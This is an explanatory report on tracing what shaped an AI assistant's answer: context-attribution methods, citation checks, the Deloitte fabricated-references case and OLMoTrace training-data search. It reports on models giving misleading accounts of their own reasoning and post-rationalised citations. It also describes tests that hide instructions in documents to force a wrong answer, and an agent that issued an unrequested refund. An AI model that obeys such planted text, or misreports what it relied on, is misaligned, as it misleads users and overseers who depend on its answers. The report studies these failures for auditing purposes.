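A value of 1 means the scores put every subset in the right order, and 0 means their order is uncorrelated with the right one. Over all eight subsets of the example, the Shapley values get 0.93 and the leave-one-out scores get 0.85. So a method can get a fairly high LDS even when it ranks the least important sentence first. An investigator who cares about one sentence should remove it, along with anything that repeats it, and check the effect on the answer.

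### Searching long documents

A caseworker might give the model a manual with hundreds of passages, many of them repetitive. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to find the influential ones by searching in groups. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it scores eight groups of 25 and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It splits those in half, scores the ten halves, keeps the top five again, and continues until each group is a single passage. The group scores can come from Shapley values, leave-one-out or other methods.

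They tested this by hiding an instruction to give a specific wrong answer at five random places in each document. In one set, the documents averaged about 11,000 words, which they divided into 100-word passages. Each method then had to name five passages. Precision is the share of the named passages that contained the hidden instruction:

| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Seconds per answer |
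|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 sampled orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Shapley values, 20 sampled orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |

Leave-one-out did badly because, as in the worked example, removing one copy of the instruction left four others. Giving the model each passage on its own worked very well here, since any copy was enough to produce the wrong answer, and it took a hundredth of the computation TracLLM needed. But it fails when an answer needs two passages. Wang and colleagues planted one sentence giving Bob's favourite phrase and another telling the model to reply with Bob's favourite phrase. Testing each passage on its own found 14 per cent of the planted text, compared with 95 per cent for TracLLM.

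These figures are probably better than an investigator would get with ordinary policy text, because a hidden command that overrides the question is about the strongest influence a passage can have. But they are directly relevant to complaints that someone put an instruction in an uploaded document to steer the answer.

### When the model already knew the answer

A low score is hard to interpret when the model may have learned a passage's content in training. The July 2026 study by Trinh and colleagues tested this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from text they used for extra training and three from text they kept out of it. When the models answered without any passages, the extra training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent, and that of another open model, Qwen3 8B, from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent.

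The four methods were ContextCite, TracLLM, TokenShapley and AttriBoT, a faster form of leave-one-out. Across three models, their rankings before and after the training had an agreement score of 0.34 to 0.56 out of 1, with the top places counting most. Using the methods' scores to label each passage as learned or new gave the correct label at most 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

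Trinh and colleagues treat the change in rankings as a fault, because a passage that supports the right answer still supports it after training. But some of the change is correct by the definition of influence, because a passage has less influence if the model would now give the same answer without it. The labelling result is a bigger problem for an investigator, because a low score could mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

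The usual tests don't expose the problem either. In the same study, ContextCite had an LDS between 0.77 and 0.97 on three standard sets of questions and summaries. It predicts the effects of removing text from the context well, but the model keeps what it learned in training when that text is removed.

Running the model once more without the policy shows whether it already gives the 21-day statement a high probability. If it does, the investigator can change "21" to "23" throughout a copy of the policy and ask the question again. If the answer changes to 23, the model takes the figure from the file when the file and its training disagree. That is good evidence that the file also mattered on 5 March, but not proof, since the original file may have agreed with what the model had already learned.

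### Influence through the model's own words

Suppose the assistant had written, "She has 21 days from the decision on 3 March. Her deadline is therefore 24 March." To explain the second sentence, the usual method keeps the first in place and removes parts of the policy. The probability of "24 March" hardly changes, because the model can still calculate the date from the first sentence. The policy therefore gets a score near zero, even though the date depends on it.

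Part of the attribution often goes to words the model has already written, because every token it writes becomes input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied a gradient method to a small open model's answers to 120 questions. The words already written received 29 per cent of the total attribution, and the question received 25 per cent. Such figures explain why a word was likely to come next, given the sentence so far, and Nguyen warns against concluding from them that the prompt did not matter. To find out which part of the prompt led to the word, the investigator has to score only the prompt. An attribution report should therefore state which words it explains, which text stayed fixed and which parts could receive a score.

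Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influences on an answer back through the earlier words. They score how much the prompt and everything the model had already written influenced each part of the answer, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to add up to 1. Then they multiply the scores along each path through the earlier words and add the results.

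Suppose the 24 March sentence gets 0.8 of its influence from the previous sentence, 0.1 from the policy and 0.1 from the question. The previous sentence gets 0.9 from the policy and 0.1 from the question. The policy's total influence on the 24 March sentence is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the question's is 0.18. In tests on four open models, this approach improved existing methods by up to 40 per cent on average. Because it discards negative scores, it cannot show that a passage made the answer less likely.

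### Earlier turns and agents

The same thing happens across a long conversation. The model summarises a document in one turn, draws a conclusion from the summary in another and repeats the conclusion ten turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution pointed to the previous turn, which confirmed that the booking was cancelled but didn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier decision that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in the booking record.

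Tokengeist, a method from Tang and colleagues, finds the turns that contributed most to a claim. If the model wrote one of those turns, Tokengeist finds what contributed most to that turn, and it repeats this step until it reaches something the user or the system prompt supplied. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the request that produced the result and traces where the details in that request came from. Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 passages from 685 conversations. Tracing back a single step found 11 to 38 per cent of the original sources, while repeating the step found 82 to 94 per cent. Language models wrote the reference answers for the test, and the researchers reviewed a sample of them.

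Tokengeist needs only the transcript, so an open model can analyse a conversation that a closed model produced. This is useful for an office that rents its assistant, but the result then shows where the open model locates a claim's information earlier in the conversation. That is closer to showing what supports the claim than what influenced the closed model.

Agents, which take a series of actions using tools, create even longer chains. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's history one step at a time and record how much each new step raises the log-probability of the final action. They then take the steps that raise it most and score each sentence by how much the action depends on it and how likely the action is given that sentence alone. In one case, a customer asked for an update on a late parcel and the agent issued a refund. The method traced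 this to a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings. In another, an agent instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair because the user had said earlier that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

Both explanations are plausible, but the study had only eight cases, which its researchers built themselves. Scoring a step when it first appears can also miss effects that come later. In an example from *LOTAPO* (2026), a method for training models that search for information, a search found the key evidence for an answer. The answer at first became less likely, and the evidence helped only after the model had worked through it. *LOTAPO* therefore deletes a step and keeps everything after it, but this can miss the step's effect if later steps repeat its content. An investigator with enough time should use both methods and look closely at any step where the results differ.

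If the agent can't be rerun, another model can read the log. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes Amazon's system, which gives a language model the user's correction and the agent's steps in reverse order, and prompts it to identify the step that introduced the error. The system identified the right step in 72.7 per cent of 60 artificial cases. It relies partly on the agent's own account of its reasoning, such as "According to the knowledge base", so its results need checking.

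### Which method to use

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the investigator can get the log-probability of a saved answer under a changed context. Anyone who runs an open model can. A commercial service that gives probabilities only for text it has just generated isn't enough, because the model may generate a different answer when the context changes.

If log-probabilities are available, ContextCite with 32 runs is a sensible start for a document of ordinary length, and TracLLM for a very long one. The investigator should then remove the top-ranked sentences together to confirm the result. Even leave-one-out works if sentences that repeat each other are treated as a single unit. In the example above, A and B together score 6.0 and C scores 0.5. Exact Shapley values are practical for up to about ten units, such as the files and turns in a short conversation, since ten units have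 1,024 combinations. If an answer was built over several turns, the investigator needs to repeat the process backwards through the turns.

Without log-probabilities, the investigator has to generate new answers and count how often each one appears. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle that asks how many hours two people need to place 360 pieces. With the full prompt, the model answered 1 in all five runs. Removing the requirement to answer in hours changed every answer, to 60 in four runs and 30 in the other. For longer answers, Wang and colleagues measure how many words and phrases the new answer shares with the old one. With GPT-4o-mini, this version of TracLLM found 90 per cent of the planted passages.

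*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests a piece of information by removing it and getting four new answers. If the original answer agreed with that piece, the paper counts the piece as influential when at most one new answer still agrees with it, and as not influential when three or four do. If two do, the case is undecided.

Four runs per question are enough for a study of thousands of questions, but not for one disputed letter. If a model gives a certain figure half the time regardless of context, there is a 5 in 16 chance that at most one of four new answers will contain it. For the benefits answer, 20 runs with the policy and 20 without would be a much fairer comparison. The runs without the policy would also show how often "ten working days" appears anyway.

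Asking the model which information it used is easier than running any of these tests, but much less reliable. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to name any information their answer depended on. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy when the suggestion had changed its answer and its accuracy when it had not. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 per cent of those cases, but also in 65 per cent of the cases where it had not changed the answer.

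Training can improve a model's explanations of its own answers. Zhou and colleagues used removal tests to label open models' answers, then trained the models to report the results, which raised four models' scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. An office can't assume its supplier has done the same, so it should treat the assistant's explanation as a suggestion of what to remove first.

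## Checking the sources an answer cites

The benefits office's assistant had its search switched off on 5 March, so its answer cited nothing. Suppose the office switches search on and asks again. The second statement in the answer now reads "Housing support is means-tested, so her savings count as well as her income [2]", and the caseworker can click [2] to open the source. Following a citation doesn't require access to the model, so a claimant, a journalist or a court can do it too. But a citation can be wrong in several ways, and a reader can't detect some of them just by opening the link.

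### How citations get into an answer

With search on, the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents and places them in the context before the model answers. The software splits its documents into short passages, often of about 100 tokens. When a question arrives, a search program scores the passages and keeps the best few. BM25, a standard scoring method, gives higher scores to passages that contain the question's words, and counts rare words more than common ones. The software then numbers the chosen passages and adds them to the question, often with an instruction to end each sentence with the number of a supporting passage.

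The model produces "[2]" by predicting the next token, as it does with any other text, so nothing guarantees that the sentence came from passage 2. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes other systems in which the model finishes its answer and a separate search then looks for documents that match each sentence. Such a citation cannot show where the sentence came from, because the model wrote the sentence before the search. Developers can also train a model on answers with citations, as they did with the LongCite models, but the trained model still produces its citations by predicting tokens.

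The checks below run from the easiest to the hardest:

| Check | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The citation |
| Does it say this? | The source, in the right version |
| Did the model rely on it? | The saved context and a way to run the model again |
| Was a better source passed over? | Every passage the search returned |

### Does the source exist?

A model without search writes references much as the assistant wrote "ten working days", by combining authors, titles and years that plausibly go together. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, mostly small or older ones, for scholarly references in four fields and looked them up in three databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent of the references had no good match. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones, which probably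 appear more often in training text. The databases have gaps, though. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the unmatched references, it found 8 that were real.

The best current models do far better, at least in law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models questions from Thai court cases and checked the statute sections they cited from memory against the Thai statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53 per cent of the sections it cited, so an office should find out which model its supplier uses.

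Search doesn't guarantee real links either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, and found that 5 to 18 per cent did not work. They then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a copy would show that the page once existed. Between 3 and 13 per cent of all the addresses had neither a working page nor an archived copy. The researchers classed these as invented, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

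None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search had an archived copy, but about two-thirds of those from OpenAI's deep research agent did, which suggests that the agent had found those pages. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool that runs this check and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken links then fell below 1 per cent.

Human reviewers often miss invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers. Misprints and gaps in the databases left some references unmatched even before chatbots, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimate that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that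 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained after peer review.

### Does the source say this?

A citation supports a claim if the cited document states the same thing. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports, fetched the pages they cited, and used another language model to judge whether each page supported the claim it was cited for. For the 11 leading models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims.

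Part of that gap may come from the test. If a passage had a single citation at the end, the test applied it to every uncited sentence before it, although the model may have meant it only for the last sentence. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Neither explains why support fell as the models searched more. The cited pages supported 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of two tool calls, and 17 per cent with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The links remained relevant throughout, so a reader who only glanced at the pages would not have noticed the missing support.

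Long reports often pass through several agents, and a claim can lose its source on the way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open research systems by comparing each agent's sentences with the text it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 per cent of sentences, and agents that wrote research notes made them in 47 to 71 per cent. In some mistakes, the agent invented content. In others, the content was sound, but the agent relied on uncited notes, dropped the citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed.

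In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports began with the agent that assembled the reports, and more than two-thirds of that agent's errors were citation mistakes. These rates are approximate because the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 76 per cent of 50 test sentences. An investigator who has the agents' intermediate notes can make the same comparison for one disputed sentence.

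The cited document must also be the right version. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. In one 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's social security payment, but the court refused because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's text gets the case wrong even though it cites the correct section. A saved copy of the benefits office's policy guards against the same mistake.

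### Did the model rely on it?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Their example is a model that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that contains that statement. The citation is correct, but the model may have answered from what it learned in training and then picked a document that supported the answer. They call this post-rationalisation.

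The means-testing statement may be an example of this. Suppose [2] leads to a government page that says savings count. The citation would then pass the first two checks, but on 5 March the model wrote the same statement without searching, so it probably didn't need the page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such citations create "a misleading facade of credibility".

To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into a document that shouldn't support it, then asked the question again. If the model cites that document, it may be matching words instead of citing what it used. Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights trained to answer with citations, cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 per cent when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it.

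Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the copied words. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages 79 to 90 per cent of the time. It had cited all of them before the planting, so the control was needed to tell whether the copied words had any effect.

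When the researchers added copied words to relevant passages that the first answer had not cited, the model cited the altered passage for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web text. The control rate was zero, so the copied words had caused the change. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

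The experiment shows that four words can move a citation, but it doesn't establish Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The Ledger citation was to the right article until someone tampered with the context. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the model may also have been following its instruction to cite the passages, since the words were in the cartoon summary. They have stronger evidence that three search agents, which developers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, were no better at citing than the original. For a single disputed citation, removing the cited passage and running the model again is a more direct test.

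### Was a better source passed over?

A citation can be accurate and still be a poor choice. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about Newton's first law that cites a science-fiction film script when a physics book would be more credible. An evaluator has to read the passages the model didn't cite as well as those it did to judge such choices.

First, though, one has to know which sentences need a citation. Xu and colleagues had people sort every sentence in 1,200 answers from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, by what it rested on. The examples here are from the benefits office:

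| What the sentence rests on | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | 87.0% | She has 21 days to ask for a review. |
| Earlier sentences in the response | 9.3% | Her deadline is therefore 24 March. |
| The model's own knowledge | 3.1% | Most reviews take about ten working days. |
| The query | 0.6% | You asked about a refused claim. |

Only sentences that rest on retrieved text should cite it. A citation after "ten working days" would be misleading, and the date needs a calculation rather than a source. However, the sorting measures whether a source supports a statement, not whether it influenced the model. The annotators chose "the model's own knowledge" only if they couldn't find or infer the content elsewhere, so the means-testing statement would count as retrieved text if any retrieved passage mentioned it. The models therefore probably took more than 3.1 per cent from training.

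The annotators then edited the citations. Most needed no change, but 11.3 per cent of the annotators' decisions added missing evidence, 6.9 per cent removed a misleading citation, and less than 3 per cent replaced a weak source with a better one. In a separate automatic evaluation, the two LongCite models left about 44 per cent of their sentences uncited. They scored about 0.56 out of 1 when missing citations were penalised and 0.84 when missing citations were ignored. GPT-4o, a general model, scored 0.90 and 0.95 on the same measures.

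Missing sources matter a great deal in law because an uncited section may contain the exception that decides a case. In *NitiBench+*, the strongest models with a search tool cited 69 to 88 per cent of the sections the court had relied on. Outsiders can seldom check commercial services for missing sources, because many services show users only the cited ones. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark for research agents tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

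### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The 237-page report appeared in July 2025 and cost about A$440,000. Accounting Times reports that Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points that the report attributed to his colleagues.

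On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references. The list is in emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released under freedom-of-information law:

| What Deloitte cited | What the journalist reported |
|---|---|
| Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021), cited on five pages | Crawford confirmed that it does not exist |
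| Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | Crawford confirmed that it does not exist; her real book is *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* (2017) |
| Carolyn Adams, a 2012 article in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal* | It appears not to exist |
| Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | The article is real but has a different title |

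*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real papers with corrupted details, and Deloitte's report had both. The Carney reference also didn't support the claim it was cited for. Deloitte used it to justify principles for designing the system, but the journalist pointed out that the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", where "conditionality" refers to the conditions attached to benefits.

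The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Newsday, 2025). Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* describes the case itself, *Amato v Commonwealth*, as fabricated. That seems to be a mistake, since Deloitte's letter of correction treats the Amato proceeding as real and says its summary contained errors.

Deloitte apologised to the employment department for what it called poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September, it told the Finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote on 8 September that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause. She demanded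 that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the fee, and the department later confirmed that Deloitte would.

The revised report, published in October, disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. In its letter about the revision, Deloitte wrote that the methodology now records the agreed use of AI in technical work, but the letter's list of changes does not mention using AI for citations. On 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive admitted in a letter that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025).

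The people who exposed these errors had no prompts, logs or access to the model. They settled two references by asking Crawford and found a third problem by reading Carney's article. People also garble references, so these checks could not establish that AI had caused the errors, and that finding rests on Deloitte's own admission.

According to the revised report, quoted in Fortune (2025), the corrections "in no way impact" its findings and recommendations. If so, the false references had not influenced the findings. If the tools had supplied real books that agreed with the text, those citations would have had just as little influence on Deloitte's conclusions, and Rudge would have found no false references.

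## Searching the training data for matching text

The policy doesn't account for the statements about means-testing and the ten working days, so their wording may come from training. An investigator can search the training data for that wording only if the developer has published the data. Suppose the supplier built the assistant on an Olmo model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has made Olmo's training data public.

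*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows which parts of an Olmo model's answer appear word for word in the training data, and in which documents. For OLMo 2 32B, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of it for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that Ai2 built in advance.

### How one lookup finds the longest match

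The index is a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, so a text of 11 words has 11 suffixes. The array lists them in alphabetical order. Take a training text that consists only of the words "most reviews take six weeks but refunds take ten working days":

| Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 6 | but refunds take ten working days |
| 11 | days |
| 1 | most reviews take six weeks but … |
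| 7 | refunds take ten working days |
| 2 | reviews take six weeks but … |
| 4 | six weeks but … |
| 3 | take six weeks but … |
| 8 | take ten working days |
| 9 | ten working days |
| 5 | weeks but … |
| 10 | working days |

The computer stores only the left-hand column, because it can read the words from the text itself. To find a phrase, it looks at the middle row, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet, and repeats this with the remaining half. Searching a trillion rows takes about 40 steps. Suffixes that start with the same words are next to each other, so the number of neighbouring rows that start with a phrase is the number of times it occurs.

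The computer next looks up the assistant's sentence, "most reviews take about ten working days". The text doesn't contain it, so the search ends where the sentence would belong in the list, between "days" and "most reviews take six weeks", because "about" comes before "six". In an alphabetical list, the suffix that shares the most opening words with the sentence must be directly above or below that place, so the computer compares the sentence with only these two rows. The sentence shares no opening words with "days" and three with the other row, so the longest match starting at "most" is "most reviews take".

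OLMoTrace repeats this search from every token in the answer. The search from "reviews" finds "reviews take", which OLMoTrace discards because the longer match already contains it. The search from "about" finds nothing, and the search from "ten" finds "ten working days". The two remaining matches cover six of the sentence's seven words, but the training text gives a review time of six weeks.

OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, introduced in the paper *Infini-gram* (2024). *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by OLMoTrace's technical lead, estimates that looking up every stretch of a 450-token answer would need 97 million disk reads and take 20 minutes. An earlier shortcut took 18 seconds because each lookup had to wait for the previous one. OLMoTrace's lookups are independent, so the computer can run them at the same time. On 98 conversations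 from Ai2's internal use of its models, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds.

### From matches to a ranked list

Most answers contain many matches of little interest, so finding them is only the first of five steps:

1. OLMoTrace finds the maximal spans, which are matches that do not lie inside a longer match. A span may not cross the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
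2. It keeps the most distinctive spans, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten passages for each span, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, the keyword score, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the search query. Colours show high, medium or low relevance.

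The second step measures distinctiveness by multiplying together the share of the training data that each token makes up:

P(span) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

Multiplying the frequencies of a span's tokens gives a lower result for a more distinctive span. Three tokens that each occur once per 1,000 tokens give one in a billion. Two tokens that each occur once per million give one in a trillion, so the shorter span ranks higher. Liu and colleagues first ranked spans by length, and switching to this formula raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 49 to 53 per cent.

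The fourth step can mislead a reader. Liu (2025) explains in *Going beyond open data* that a merged highlight may not appear whole in any single document. If one document contains "savings count as well" and another contains "as well as her income", the screen may highlight "savings count as well as her income" as one piece. Clicking on the highlight shows which document contains which part.

To test the ranking, a human expert scored the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). GPT-4o then scored them with the same rubric:

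| Settings | Judge | Average, first document | Average, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

The two judges mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the researchers used GPT-4o's scores to choose the final settings, and no person scored the results, so the scores in the last row may be slightly too high. Even by those scores, only 55 per cent of the top five documents were relevant (a score of 2 or 3). The scores also measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so a page about housing support that says savings don't count could score a 3.

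### Which models it covers

OLMoTrace launched in April 2025 with support for OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and the smaller OLMoE. It searches the data from every stage of these models' training. Ai2 added Olmo 3 in November 2025, and its July 2026 article *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* describes the tool as still in use for Olmo models. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small research models, but the announcement doesn't mention OLMoTrace.

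An investigator should therefore check that the tool covers the exact model named in the log. Models in the same family may share pretraining data but differ in post-training data. If the supplier had trained its model further on letters from other benefits offices, OLMoTrace would not search those letters. The supplier could index them itself, because Ai2 has published the core of the code. If a model's training data is secret, nobody outside the company that trained it can index that data, which is one reason for an office to consider open-data models when it chooses a supplier.

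### When a match misleads

A match shows only that the same words occur in the same order in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of an answer, evidence for it or citations. Ai2 was less careful when it announced Olmo 3, writing that the tool lets people see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

Stock phrases are the most common false positives. *Navigating the Ocean* describes an answer about the singer Celine Dion in which the phrase "has been involved in philanthropy" matched a document about someone else. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly stated that he had co-founded a company and worked at Anthropic. One phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", matched a document about a man called Matt Hall. None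 of the documents Willison saw were related to him.

Longer matches can also mislead if many texts copy the same source. OLMoTrace found ten documents containing an OLMo model's statement that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. Liu reasonably suggests that users can be more confident in the claim if they check that such documents come from trusted sources, but ten websites that copied one encyclopedia entry provide only one piece of evidence. The matches also don't show which copy the model learned from, or whether it would have made the statement without them.

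Some content has only one usual wording. An OLMo model solving a competition problem wrote out the formula for choosing 4 things from 10, with the answer 210, and the same line appeared in its post-training data. Liu suggests that the model could have memorised it. But a model that had learned the general method would write the same line, so we can't tell from the match whether the model memorised the line or calculated it.

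Even rare wording is weaker evidence than it seems. Ai2's July article describes work by Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and his colleagues. They looked for expressions that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's web text. Such expressions made up 41.6 per cent of the text in 200 top-selling self-published books with substantial detected AI text, and 37.2 per cent in 200 with none detected. Chakrabarty calls matches of this kind "circumstantial evidence", and the small difference between the two groups suggests that a single match is weak evidence.

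A match is more informative when the content is unusual and few documents contain it. OLMo 2 13B gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples, and Ai2 removed statements about cutoff dates from the data for the 32B model. Post-training data makes up less than 0.04 per cent of the tokens that OLMoTrace searches for the 32B model, but an investigator who left it out could have missed the likely source. Retraining the 13B model without those examples would have tested whether they caused the error.

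### What an exact search misses

An exact search misses a passage if even one word differs. It won't connect the assistant's sentence about savings and income to a training document that reads "capital is taken into account in addition to earnings", although both make the same point. It also won't find a German page from which the model learned the same rule. Research on memorisation has the same problem. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found significantly more memorised text when they also counted near-verbatim copies.

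Facts that the model combined from different documents are even harder to find. One document may explain that housing support is means-tested, and another that means tests include savings. Neither states the assistant's conclusion that savings affect eligibility for housing support, so searching for the conclusion's wording won't find them.

OLMoTrace's filters also hide some exact matches. The second step drops most spans, and is likely to drop a short span made of common words even if it contains the disputed figure. When a phrase occurs 5,000 times, OLMoTrace shows a random sample of ten passages, which will probably not include the one about the benefits office. Infini-gram has a public website that can count a phrase in several open datasets and find documents containing a combination of terms. An investigator could use it to search for the office's name together with "working days",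 if the site covers the model's training data.

### Looking for the one document behind an answer

*DataDignity*, by researchers at Microsoft, tests whether other methods can find a source when its wording doesn't match the answer's. To know where each fact came from, the researchers had language models write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine open models on it, the largest with 8 billion weights, and asked five short questions about each article.

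FakeWiki also contains altered versions of every article. Some are paraphrases, and others put the same facts in an article on an unrelated subject. A third kind, called anti-documents, keeps the topic and most of the wording but removes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. In the benefits office example, an anti-document would be a page about the office's reviews with the review time deleted. A method that matches only on topic will rank that page near the top.

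The researchers compared eleven versions of standard search methods with two of their own. Most of the standard methods turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for similar embeddings. SteerFuse also uses the model's internal activity. It averages this activity as the model processes each document, then measures how closely the average points towards the words of the answer.

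ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns from answers whose source article is known. It gives each document a score s, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log [exp(s(right)) / (exp(s(right)) + sum of exp(s(wrong)) over the wrong documents)]

If the right document scores 16 and the only wrong one scores 14, the fraction in brackets is 0.88. If both score 16, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is larger. Because the wrong documents include anti-documents, the network has to learn to separate pages that contain the answer from similar pages that don't. The researchers trained it on 80 per cent of the articles and tested it on the rest.

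The figures below are the percentage of answers for which a correct document appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models:

| How the researchers asked the question | Best standard method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Within a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Among unrelated text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| With many words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
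| Indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Ranking a correct document first is harder than getting one into the top ten. ScoringModel ranked a correct document first for 40 to 60 per cent of answers to plain questions, depending on the model, but for no more than 12 per cent of answers to indirect questions. About 96 per cent of SteerFuse's gain from combining its two kinds of evidence came from ordinary text similarity, so the model's internals contributed little to its advantage.

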